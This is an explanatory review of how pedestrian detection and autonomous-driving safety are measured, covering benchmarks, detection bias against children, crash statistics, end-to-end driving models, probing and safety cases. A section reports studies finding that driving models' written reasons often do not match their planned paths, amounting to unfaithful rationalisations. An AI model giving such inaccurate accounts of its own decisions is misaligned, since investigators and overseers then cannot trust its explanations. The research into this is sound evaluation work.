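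On Waymo's benchmark, *STELLAR* (2026) reports 75.7% for one version of its model, using a form of AP that also accounts for which way each object faces. This figure can't be compared with the nuScenes figures because the benchmarks have different classes and matching rules.

A detector's mAP alone does not show how many pedestrians it misses, because the score also falls for false alarms, for boxes in slightly the wrong place and for mistakes about trailers and barriers. An mAP of 72% therefore doesn't mean that the detector misses 28% of pedestrians.

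### Which people the score covers

Within the pedestrian class, someone standing in the car's lane counts as much as someone walking away behind the car. If 20 of 1,000 labelled people are in the car's path, a detector that misses only those 20 has the same recall as one that misses only 20 people behind the car.

The benchmark also excludes some people from its scores. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that nuScenes scores pedestrians only if they are within 40 metres and at least one lidar or radar reading came back from them. Uber's car in Tempe needed 42 metres to stop, so under this rule its score would not have reflected anything its software did while there was still time to stop. With a half-second delay and firm braking, a car travelling at 65 mph needs about 75 metres to stop.

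Even within 40 metres, some people are much harder to detect than others. *AmodalBox* (2026) introduces a tool that labels recordings automatically and compares it with an earlier tool, OpenBox. Both run on recordings rather than in a moving car, but the results show that an average score can hide large differences in how well a tool detects different people.

| Lidar points on the person | Missed by the new tool | Missed by OpenBox | Share of nuScenes pedestrians |
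|---|---|---|---|
| More than 40 | 1.4% | 32.1% | 9% |
| 16 to 40 | 3.7% | 25.7% | 12% |
| 6 to 15 | 37.0% | 33.8% | 33% |
| 1 to 5 | 84.4% | 59.7% | 46% |

Weighting each row by its share of pedestrians gives an overall recall of about 48% for the new tool and 55% for OpenBox. But OpenBox misses almost a third of the people with the most lidar points, while the new tool misses fewer than one in 70. People with many points are usually close to the car and in clear view, so the new tool would probably be better for emergency braking despite its lower overall recall.

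Groups with few examples in a dataset have little effect on the score. Given the class counts in *NuScenes Dataset*, a detector that found every adult and no children would still have a pedestrian recall of about 99%. Its pedestrian AP would fall by about one point and its mAP, an average over ten classes, by about a tenth of a point. If recall were calculated separately for adults and children and then averaged, it would be 50%, making the failure obvious.

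The same problem can arise during training. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that ordinary training gives every example equal weight, whereas safety engineers usually define risk as the frequency of a harm multiplied by its severity. By that definition, a rare error that kills someone can matter as much as a common one that dents a bumper. Developers can give dangerous cases more weight in training or include more examples of them, but they have to identify those cases first.

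### When the detector misses the same person every time

A car usually has many chances to detect someone, which makes a single missed frame harmless. Suppose 1,000 people each appear in ten frames, and a detector misses 5% of these 10,000 appearances. If every miss is independent, the chance that it misses a particular person in all ten frames is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

But the 500 misses could also come from 50 people whom the detector misses in all ten frames. Recall is 95% in both cases. If the misses are independent, a tracker could bridge nearly all the gaps, but it can't track the 50 people whom the detector never reports.

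Real misses probably fall between these extremes. A person's posture, their clothing and the parked van hiding their legs seldom change much in a tenth of a second, so a detector that misses someone in one frame is more likely to miss them in the next. Different sensors can also miss the same people. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of people independently, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. But if the people they miss are all standing behind vans, adding the lidar may hardly help.

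The nuScenes tracking test includes a measure called longest gap duration. For each object, the scoring program finds the longest period during which the tracker lost it, then averages these periods over all objects. An object the tracker never found counts as lost for its whole time in view. The winner of the 2019 tracking challenge averaged 1.38 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph covers 18.5 metres. With the same tracking method, PointPillars averaged 5.93 seconds and MonoDIS 3.35, although their mAP was nearly the same.

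This measure is more informative than a per-frame miss rate, but it is still an average. If a tracker follows 99 people without a gap and loses one for ten seconds, its average gap is only 0.1 seconds. To find that failure, testers would have to look at the worst cases individually.

### Children, skin tone and darkness

The people a detector repeatedly misses may have something in common. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors on street photographs from four datasets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and the American dataset BDD100k. They labelled 20,115 people as adults or children and 16,070 as male or female, and used existing skin-tone labels for 3,513 people in BDD100k. The table gives the average share of each group that the detectors missed.

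| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men and boys | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women and girls | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The eight detectors missed children almost twice as often as adults, a gap of 20 percentage points, and every one did worse on children. One of the best, Cascade R-CNN, missed 5% of adults and 27% of children, so choosing a more accurate detector reduces the problem without removing it. The night figure for children is less certain because the night-only dataset contains just 68 children.

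Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they look smaller in the image. A 1.2-metre child 27 metres away appears as tall as a 1.75-metre adult 40 metres away. If a detector needs a certain number of pixels to recognise a person, a car approaching at 30 mph would detect the child nearly a second later than the adult.

Detecting children as reliably as adults would raise overall recall on a benchmark by only about 0.2 percentage points if the benchmark had the same share of children as nuScenes.

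The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues found no significant average difference in how often detectors missed people with darker and lighter skin, and the three detectors that did show a significant difference missed people with lighter skin more often. Khoshkdahan and colleagues report that earlier work by Wilson and colleagues found 2.8% lower precision for people with darker skin in poor light. Li and colleagues had only 789 people with darker skin, all from one dataset, so their result is weak evidence that no detector performs worse for darker skin. They also found no significant average difference by gender overall, but at night the detectors missed women and girls significantly more often.

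Darkness made detection worse for every group. The early nuScenes detectors also scored lower at night, by 55% and 58% for two that used cameras and by 36% for PointPillars. PointPillars used only lidar, which supplies its own light, so darkness alone can't explain its lower score. The nuScenes team notes that night scenes contain very few objects and are harder to annotate.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people whose legs were straight and close together 6.8 percentage points more often than people whose legs were apart or bent. They also missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, and 3 points more often than people facing the car. The study did not retest age or skin tone.

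A car particularly needs to detect people waiting at the kerb, who often have their legs together, and people crossing in front of it, who usually appear side-on. The gaps were about as large among people who appeared more than 110 pixels tall, so small size in the image doesn't explain them. The miss rate also rose by 21.1 points on average when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, compared with 4.7 when an eye, ear or the nose was hidden. A parked car can hide the legs and hips of someone standing behind it, leaving only their head and shoulders visible.

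Both studies tested research detectors on single photographs. Robotaxis can combine many frames, and most also have lidar, so their miss rates are probably much lower. Companies would have to publish results for each group to show whether the gaps between groups are smaller too.

### Measuring the effect on the planner

Some errors matter far more than others, so researchers have tried weighting each error by its effect on the car's driving. In 2020 the nuScenes team added a measure called planning KL-divergence (PKL). A test program runs the same planner twice, once with the annotators' boxes and once with the detector's, and compares the plans. If the plans are identical, PKL is 0.

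The planner in this test outputs probabilities for what the car will do next. In a simplified version with only two options, slowing down and carrying on, the difference between the plans is

D = Σ P · ln(P / Q)

where P is the probability of each option with the annotators' boxes and Q its probability with the detector's. Suppose a pedestrian is ahead, and with the annotators' boxes the planner gives slowing down a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses the pedestrian and this falls to 0.1, D is about 1.76. If the detector misses someone behind the car instead, the probability might change only from 0.9 to 0.89, and D is about 0.0005. Recall treats the two misses as equal, but by this measure one is more than 3,000 times worse.

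PKL does not show whether a change is dangerous. If the road is clear and the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the probability of slowing down might rise from 0.1 to 0.9. D is again 1.76, although braking unnecessarily is usually much less harmful than driving into someone.

The result also depends on the planner. If the planner ignores pedestrians on the pavement, a detector can miss all of them without affecting PKL. PKL compares the detector's output with annotators' labels, so it can't penalise a detector for missing someone the annotators left out.

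PKL also doesn't test whether the planner's decisions are good. In San Francisco, the Cruise car correctly tracked the woman while it sped up near her. Its planner would probably have done the same with perfect bounding boxes, so PKL would have been close to zero at that point.

Other measures use geometry instead of a planner. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests a version of NDS that penalises a box if it leaves part of the object uncovered, as seen from the car. A box that stops half a metre short of someone's outstretched arm could lead the planner to pass too close, even if the box's centre is nearly right. The paper compares camera, lidar and combined detectors on nuScenes, and finds that some apparent gains in mAP and NDS may shrink under the new score. Ordinary NDS still has some use for judging planning, as Fong and colleagues cite evidence that it tracks planning performance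 better than mAP does.

### Crash rates per mile

Crash statistics avoid many of these problems because they measure the outcome people care about. Waymo's researchers compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, through January 2025, with estimates for human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The fleet had driven nearly five times that distance by June 2026.

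These large differences are better evidence of average safety than any detection score, but they don't show that the cars detect people better than human drivers do. A car can also avoid crashes by driving slowly, staying off difficult roads or asking a remote worker for help, and other road users may get out of its way. The figures for crashes that injure anyone, including passengers, need further caution because Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger who could be hurt.

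Even a large fleet has driven too few miles to compare its rate of the most serious crashes with the national rate. About 7,300 pedestrians died on US roads in 2023, when vehicles travelled roughly 3.2 trillion miles, so there was about one death for every 440 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 271 million miles would have about 0.6 pedestrian deaths on average and a 54% chance of having none. A fleet would need to drive about 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below the national one. City streets have more pedestrians than the average American road, so a fair comparison might need fewer miles, but it would still take a long time to detect a difference from deaths alone.

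A good average can also hide situations in which the car does worse than people. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, including five near school entrances, and robotaxis have 150 over the same distance, including 50 near school entrances. The robotaxis have 85% fewer injury crashes overall, but ten times as many near school entrances.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. By Waymo's account, none of the school bus violations behind its 2025 recall involved a collision. The software release that Waymo blamed was also on the road for less than three months. A crash rate that covers several years of driving mostly describes older software, and a new release can introduce a fault that the older software didn't have.

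For rare situations, failures per encounter are more informative than crashes per mile. For school buses, a company would count how often its cars meet one with its stop arm out and how often they drive past it. For children near schools, it would record how fast its cars approach parked or queuing vehicles at drop-off time and how often they brake hard for a child. Companies could collect these figures from ordinary driving, without waiting for enough children to be hit to calculate a crash rate.

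## Driving models without an explicit category for a pedestrian

An end-to-end driving model can plan a path without outputting bounding boxes, in which case detection scores can't measure it. Its developers don't have to define "pedestrian" anywhere in the model. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the end-to-end approach. Their cars still have to stop for people, so their models have to learn some substitute for the category.

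### Learning from recorded driving

Developers train these models mainly by imitation. The network receives a short piece of recorded driving and predicts what the human driver did next. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that uses two seconds of camera video and the car's own recent motion. It plans about six seconds ahead, as 64 positions a tenth of a second apart. NVIDIA's recordings cover 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. In its simplest form, the loss that this kind of training reduces is

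L = Σ (distance between predicted and recorded position)²

added up over all the positions.

Pedestrians affect this formula only through what the driver did. If the driver braked at 2 metres per second squared for a man at a crosswalk, then after three seconds the recorded car is 9 metres behind where it would have been at a steady speed. A network that planned to hold that speed has a 9-metre error at that point, and training adjusts it to use whatever in the images predicts the braking. If the driver passed a woman on the pavement without changing speed, the loss is the same whether or not the network registers her.

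The network's information about people is in its activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another as it runs. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning, but some developers add outputs that people can read. The network in *DiffVLA++* (2025) plans a path and also outputs boxes for up to 32 road users and a labelled map of an area 64 metres square. Training on these extra tasks teaches the network to include information about road users in the activations it uses to plan the path.

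Driving models can also use text. A vision-language model is trained on both images and text, so it can answer questions about a picture. A vision-language-action model also outputs a driving path, and it can first write a reason for that path, such as that it is stopping for someone in the crosswalk.

### Waymo's and NVIDIA's models

Waymo's research model *EMMA* (2024) was a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, that took in camera images and wrote out its planned path, the objects it found and the layout of the road as text. In such a model, "pedestrian" is a word with the associations it has in Gemini's training data.

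Waymo's later design has more structure. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with two components. One quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data, and outputs both a list of objects and activations. The other is a vision-language model, trained using Gemini, for rare and complicated scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Waymo can train the whole model as one network, but its engineers can still read the list of objects.

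NVIDIA released its newest driving model, *Alpamayo 2 Super*, in August 2026. According to NVIDIA, it has 34 billion parameters and was trained on about 115,000 hours of driving video, with 3.7 million written explanations of driving decisions. It outputs a path and a reason, and can also draw boxes around the objects it refers to. NVIDIA suggests using it to train smaller models that fit in a car.

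Models trained on written explanations still learn categories from them. For Alpamayo-R1, annotators recorded which objects had influenced the driver and whether each was a vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user. They could add other factors freely, but they chose the driving decision from a fixed list. An annotator would still have to decide whether someone in a wheelchair is a pedestrian, and the model would learn to describe wheelchair users the same way.

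### What a model gains without a fixed list

An end-to-end model doesn't need a label for a loose horse. If drivers in the recordings slowed for horses, the model can learn to slow from the training loss alone. A vision-language model can use general knowledge to handle things that rarely appear in driving recordings. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road where the lanes are still physically clear. Lidar would show room to pass, but the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

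Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds the example of a police officer giving hand signals at a crash. It says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own. Waymo therefore uses them for hints, and a faster component controls the car.

NVIDIA's results suggest that writing a reason improves the path somewhat. On a set of difficult recordings, Alpamayo-R1's paths were on average 0.87 metres from the driver's, compared with 0.99 metres for a model of the same size trained to output only a path. In simulation, Alpamayo-R1 had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. But the distances are for only the best of six proposed paths, and the simulation had 75 scenes, in which pedestrians followed their recorded paths whatever the car did.

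NVIDIA reports that its newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, scored 1.50 over 913 simulated scenes, only slightly above the 1.37 for its predecessor, Alpamayo 1.5, and the margins of error overlap. *Alpamayo-R1* defines this score as the average number of kilometres between events in which the car leaves the road or has a close encounter. If the definition hasn't changed, the new model averages about 1.5 kilometres between such events in these scenes, which are harder than ordinary driving.

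### Copying the wrong cue

Training a network to imitate drivers rewards it for using any cue that predicts what the driver did, whether or not that cue was the cause. Drivers often brake for a pedestrian just after the car in front has braked. A network could learn to respond to the brake lights, do well on recordings of such drives, and then fail to slow down for a pedestrian when its car is the first at the crosswalk.

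The car's own motion is an even easier cue. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 moments when a driver is slowing or about to slow for a pedestrian, and in 950 of them the driver has already started to brake. A network that continues the car's present motion predicts those 950 fairly well without using the cameras. It fails in the other 50, the only ones that require it to start braking.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found signs of this problem in vision-language driving models. Planning scores fell sharply when the researchers removed navigation instructions and information about the car's motion, but hardly changed when they removed the written reasoning. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that planning in that experiment could remain strong even without images.

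NVIDIA chose its labelled moments to make this shortcut harder to use. When a driver had yielded to a pedestrian or cyclist, NVIDIA picked the moment half a second before the car began to slow or steer away, when its motion didn't yet reveal the decision. Annotators also had to identify the causes using only the video up to that moment, so they couldn't explain the braking by something that appeared later.

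The reason is still inferred, however. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) points out that the same motion can have different causes, so a driver who slows near a crosswalk may be slowing for a speed bump. People verified only about a tenth of the explanations in NVIDIA's dataset, and vision-language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the others.

If the network learns the wrong cue, there may be no label that reveals it. Investigators of the Tempe crash could see which category the software had assigned at each moment. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, point out that end-to-end training removes the interfaces where engineers used to test each component. Developers then have to change the training data, largely by guesswork, and retrain the model.

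### Whether the answers depend on the images

One way to test for shortcuts is to take the images away. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a test with 20,498 questions about driving scenes. Models are tested with clean images, images degraded in various ways, and no images at all. A model that gets its answers from the images should do much worse without them.

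*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) reports that DriveBench showed models often give plausible answers without using the images. This was partly because of the questions. In one set about the car's behaviour, the correct answer was "going straight" about 78.6% of the time, so a program could get that score by always giving this answer. A high score without images therefore shows that the questions are a poor test, but it doesn't show that a model ignores images when it has them.

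Manalu and colleagues tested this more directly by blanking the cameras of four driving models. The planned paths shifted by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average, so the models use the images, but this doesn't show that they use the part with the pedestrian in it.

A newer benchmark, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can identify which objects matter. It sorts the objects in nuScenes scenes into those affecting the car now, those that could start to affect it within half a second, and those with no plausible effect. At a junction, these might be a green light, a pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk and a parked car, respectively. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of 7,285 questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing.

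That model was Cosmos-Reason-2, which isn't specialised for driving. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with the same language backbone, scored only 36.9%. Scores below chance may partly reflect formatting, since the researchers marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't parse it. The ten driving models also scored 6.8 percentage points lower on irrelevant objects than on objects that affected the car, which suggests that they tend to mistake conspicuous things for causes.

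Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a model's score on these questions and the error in its planned paths. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. The result gives reason not to treat good answers as evidence of good driving, but it is too imprecise to show that the two are unrelated.

### Looking for a pedestrian in the activations

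Researchers can also examine the activations themselves. A linear probe is a simple classifier that they train on a network's activations. It calculates

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

where the a's are activations and the w's and b are numbers learned from examples. The probe reports a pedestrian if s is above zero. If such a simple formula can separate images with a pedestrian from images without one, the activations contain that information in an easily usable form.

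*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models small enough for a car's computer on simulated driving images that differed in only one feature, such as whether a pedestrian was there. Probes could detect the presence of an object or person from the middle of the image-processing layers to the end of the network. The study did not find a similarly explicit signal for which way the object or person was facing, which is a useful clue to whether a pedestrian will cross. Even the signal for presence weakened quickly as the object or person got farther away.

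In some cases the probe succeeded but the model still answered wrongly. A network can therefore contain information about a pedestrian's presence without using it, so a successful probe is not enough evidence that a car will stop. A probe may also find information that was already easy to extract from the input. To allow for this, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) subtracts the score of a probe trained on the raw input. It applies this method to surrounding vehicles, not pedestrians.

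Changing the activations gives stronger evidence, because it shows whether they affect the driving. Motzkus and Bernhard use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set:

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a pattern and each z is its strength, which is zero for most patterns at any moment. The researchers set one strength to its average value and measured how much this changed the driving model's scores for a possible path. By suppressing patterns associated with errors, they improved collision avoidance and compliance with traffic lights without retraining the model.

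People still have to name the patterns, partly by looking at the scenes that activate each one most. If a pattern responds to walkers, pushchairs and mannequins, someone has to decide whether to call it "pedestrian", much as an annotator would. A system that warns of failures can work without these names. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a separate probe to give such warnings from the driving model's activations, leaving the model itself unchanged.

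Developers can also build the concepts into a model from the start. *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025) presents a detector whose activations represent body parts, so engineers can check which parts led it to detect a person. This makes errors easier to explain, but developers must define the concepts, which end-to-end models let them avoid.

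### Whether the stated reason is the real one

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that a driving model's written reasons, which seem to make it easier to inspect, may be rationalisations that read well but have no causal link to its path. NVIDIA tried to prevent this with a training reward of 1 if the speed and steering described in the model's reason both matched its path, and 0 otherwise. The company reports that this stage of training improved consistency between reasons and paths by 37%.

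Manalu and colleagues tested the link by letting a model write its reason, editing the text, and having the model plan again from the same images. One edit replaced a reason about stopping for a pedestrian with a statement that the way ahead was clear. Any change of wording might affect the path, so they subtracted the effect of merely paraphrasing the reason. The table gives the average shift in the path on one set of 349 driving events. The last column covers events in which the original reason mentioned going left or right.

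| Model | Reason deleted | Reason rewritten with a different decision | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's path shifted more when the reason was missing than when it was wrong, so the presence of text mattered more than its content. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to the content, but even a different decision in the text had only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. For both Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted which side the path ended on no better than chance.

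The coin-toss result may exaggerate the mismatch, because many of these reasons describe a small nudge within the lane, which a bend in the road can hide. At 30 mph, a car covers about 86 metres in 6.4 seconds. Over that distance, a left-hand bend with a radius of one kilometre would move it 3.7 metres to the left, hiding a half-metre nudge to the right. But bends in both directions should partly cancel out, and Alpamayo 1.5's typical "left" and "right" paths ended only a centimetre apart.

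The researchers also erased objects from the images. The new reasons no longer mentioned the missing object, which suggests that the text depends on the scene. But in one example, removing a stopped truck changed the text from nudging right to nudging left, while the path stayed almost the same.

A weak link between the model's written reason and the car's path isn't always dangerous. If the model writes that a crosswalk is empty when it isn't, a path that depends mainly on the cameras is safer than one that follows the written reason. But if the car hit someone, investigators couldn't rely on the written reason to explain why.

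### Adding an explicit check

Waymo checks its learned driving model with a separate validation layer, which examines every path the model proposes and can block one that risks a collision or breaks a physical limit or traffic law. The layer itself uses AI rather than only hand-written rules. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Waymo gave no figures for this comparison, and the argument favours its own approach over its competitors'.

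A basic collision check compares the car's planned position at each moment with the predicted position of everything nearby, and rejects the path if any gap is too small. Unlike the learned model, this check needs explicit definitions. It needs a rule for which occupied space counts as an obstacle, and a forecast of how each thing will move, which may depend on whether it is a person. Checking that the car gives way at a crosswalk also requires representing the crosswalk and who has priority there. Waymo says it keeps explicit objects, attributes and road features in its model partly to allow this kind of validation.

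NVIDIA needs a similar definition to train Alpamayo-R1. It penalises the model for planned paths that collide with surrounding obstacles, and the training program can detect a collision only if someone has specified what those obstacles are.

A check on a driving model adds little if it fails in the same situations as the model. For example, if both depend on one detector and it misses a person, the check won't block a path toward that person. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but in its 2025 description, one decoder produces both the car's path and signals for validating it. The company hasn't published enough detail to show how much the layer shares with the driving model.

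The layer also can't enforce a rule that depends on a concept it doesn't represent. Waymo described the layer in December 2025, and the following spring its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio and between cones into closed freeway lanes. How the layer assessed those paths isn't public, but both could pass a basic collision check, because floodwater can look like flat road and the gaps between cones are empty.

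## How safety is specified, argued and checked

A self-driving car's software can only enforce rules that somebody has written down, and people have never had to write down most of what they expect from a driver. They expect the car to be sensible around people, but its engineers need a specification, such as a distance, a miss rate or a list of categories. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) trace this semantic gap between expectation and specification to three causes.

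City streets are too varied to describe completely, and they keep changing. When electric scooters appeared, for example, many detection datasets contained no scooter riders. Abrecht and colleagues expect that detectors would generally have classified them as pedestrians. The software is also too complex for its makers to predict everything it will do. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so its specification has to cover decisions that drivers used to make without instructions, such as whether to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle.

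Developers often use machine learning because they can't write an exact definition of something like a pedestrian. The training data then serve as the definition, and the developers have to show that the network learned what they meant. Burton and colleagues give the example of a detector that puts the probability of a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human viewer, it gives 26% for a human and 67% for a road sign. A trained network has no rule behind the second answer that an engineer could find and compare with the intention, as they could in hand-written software. The second answer also doesn't break a requirement unless somebody has specified how much the answer may change between frames.

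Developers can narrow the gap by restricting the car to fewer streets and better weather, or by having it stop when it is unsure. For borderline cases, Burton and colleagues suggest reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. A team compares its judgements about particular situations with its general principles and revises either until they agree. For example, a team that begins with "never cross a solid line" might decide that the car should cross one to avoid a fallen cyclist, and then rewrite the rule. This makes the specification clearer, but only for situations the team has thought of.

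The same three causes make it harder to hold anyone to account after a crash. *Mind the Gaps* describes a responsibility gap. People usually deserve blame only for things they could control and understand, and engineers may have been unable to control or foresee a particular decision, though careless ignorance is still no excuse. There is also a liability gap. In English law, an employer is normally liable when an employee drives negligently, but a car isn't a legal person and can't be negligent, so an injured pedestrian may have to prove that a company was at fault. In 2018, Britain addressed this for automated vehicles by making insurers pay. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product, so victims of defective software don't have to prove negligence.

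### From a sentence to a number

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, show how engineers can turn an intention into something measurable. They start with a requirement for one situation, that the car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, because "do not hit a pedestrian" is too broad to test.

Next they work out when the detector has to be right. They assume a top speed of 60 km/h (37 mph) and comfortable braking that slows the car by 20 km/h every second, and conclude that the car needs about 50 metres. The detector must therefore identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, and locate them correctly, when the car is 50 metres away.

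Those figures give a braking distance of only 25 metres, since the car would average 30 km/h for three seconds. The other 25 metres could allow for a delay of 1.5 seconds or for braking half as hard, but the paper gives neither reason. The difference matters because a person 50 metres away is half as tall in the image as one 25 metres away. If engineers write down each step of a derivation, other people can find problems like this one.

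The team then sets two limits on the detector's errors. It may miss a person in no more than one of every five frames, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. At the camera's rate of 30 frames a second, five frames last a sixth of a second, in which the car travels 2.8 metres. The detector must also place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position, a margin the team judged sufficient.

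These limits depend on assumptions about people. The team cautiously counts anyone within a metre of the crossing as intending to cross. But it also assumes that nobody crosses anywhere else, so the requirement would not have covered the woman who died in Tempe.

Limits on the detector lead to requirements for its training data. For example, the boxes annotators draw around pedestrians must contain the whole person, because a box that cut off an arm could hide a position error of more than 50 centimetres. The boxes may be at most 10% larger than necessary, or the car would treat free space as a person. The pedestrians in the data must be "of a type that may use crossings on UK roads".

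That last requirement brings back the original difficulty, because someone still has to know which types those are. When Gauerhof and colleagues checked a public dataset called JAAD, they used their own knowledge to notice that it lacked people with disabilities, people of different skin colours or ethnicities, people with umbrellas and people running. The recordings came from North America and Eastern Europe, and most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres.

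Averaged over several levels of false alarms, a detector trained on JAAD missed 29% of people more than 50 pixels tall and 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels tall. The team could not test the one-in-five limit because it did not have the rest of the software. The exercise produced a list of what was missing, which a single accuracy score would not have done, but it did not produce a safe detector.

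### Letting human eyesight set the limit

Developers can avoid part of the definition problem by judging the software against people. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the software's answers either.

To make this testable, they measure how much an image has changed with

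Δ = 1 − VIF

where VIF is an existing measure of how much visual information survives the change. Δ is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and it approaches 1 as the image becomes unrecognisable. About 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in photographs altered in eight ways, including blur, changes in brightness and artificial frost. For frost, the results led to a requirement that the software's accuracy must not fall for any Δ up to 0.84. A second requirement covers consistency, so that the share of images that keep their original label must not fall for any Δ up to 0.91.

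The method needs no description of what a car looks like, and would work the same way for pedestrians. Its weakness is that it compares the software only with itself. Suppose a detector finds 60% of wheelchair users in clear photographs. It meets the accuracy requirement if it also finds 60% of them in frosty ones, though people would recognise nearly all of them in both. Developers therefore need a separate requirement for the clear photographs. Human sight is also a low standard at night, when lidar can detect someone a driver would miss.

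*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), found little work that systematically derives requirements for learned components from those for the whole vehicle. It calls "pedestrian" an "inherently unspecifiable concept". Even one person's understanding of a category can drift. In an experiment the survey cites, people who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, gave the same label only 81% of the time.

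Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that developers should write a partial specification and monitor the system in use to cover the rest. A partial specification states some things that must be true of every pedestrian without defining the term. For example, it might say that a person can't turn into a road sign between two frames. That rule would have caught the detector's error in *Mind the Gaps*, though it doesn't help decide whether someone on a hoverboard is a pedestrian.

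### A complete safety case for a simple system

Developers present their requirements and evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies publish few safety cases in full. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full one, published with the software and data, for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. SMIRK's developers warn against using it in a real car.

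Its operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h (43 mph) on a rural road through open fields, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The requirements cover only people who are upright, so the safety case does not cover someone sitting or lying in the road.

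When radar indicates that the car will reach an object in less than four seconds, SMIRK uses a neural network to check the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. Simple rules then reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

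The anomaly detector is there to stop the car from braking for things that aren't people. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Because it has practised only on the training images, it should rebuild familiar things well and unfamiliar ones badly. The software calculates

e = average of (original pixel value − rebuilt pixel value)²

and rejects the detection if e is above 0.004. Once it has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images contain. The developers switched this check off for objects within 10 metres because it was unreliable there.

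The simulator supplied eight human figures: six adults in ordinary or business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. Each appeared in 616 short scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. The developers trained the pedestrian detector on only three of the adults and kept the boy, the road worker and a woman in business clothes for the final test. They used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders as unfamiliar objects. Engineers who had not worked on the detector ran the final test on 208,884 images.

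| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

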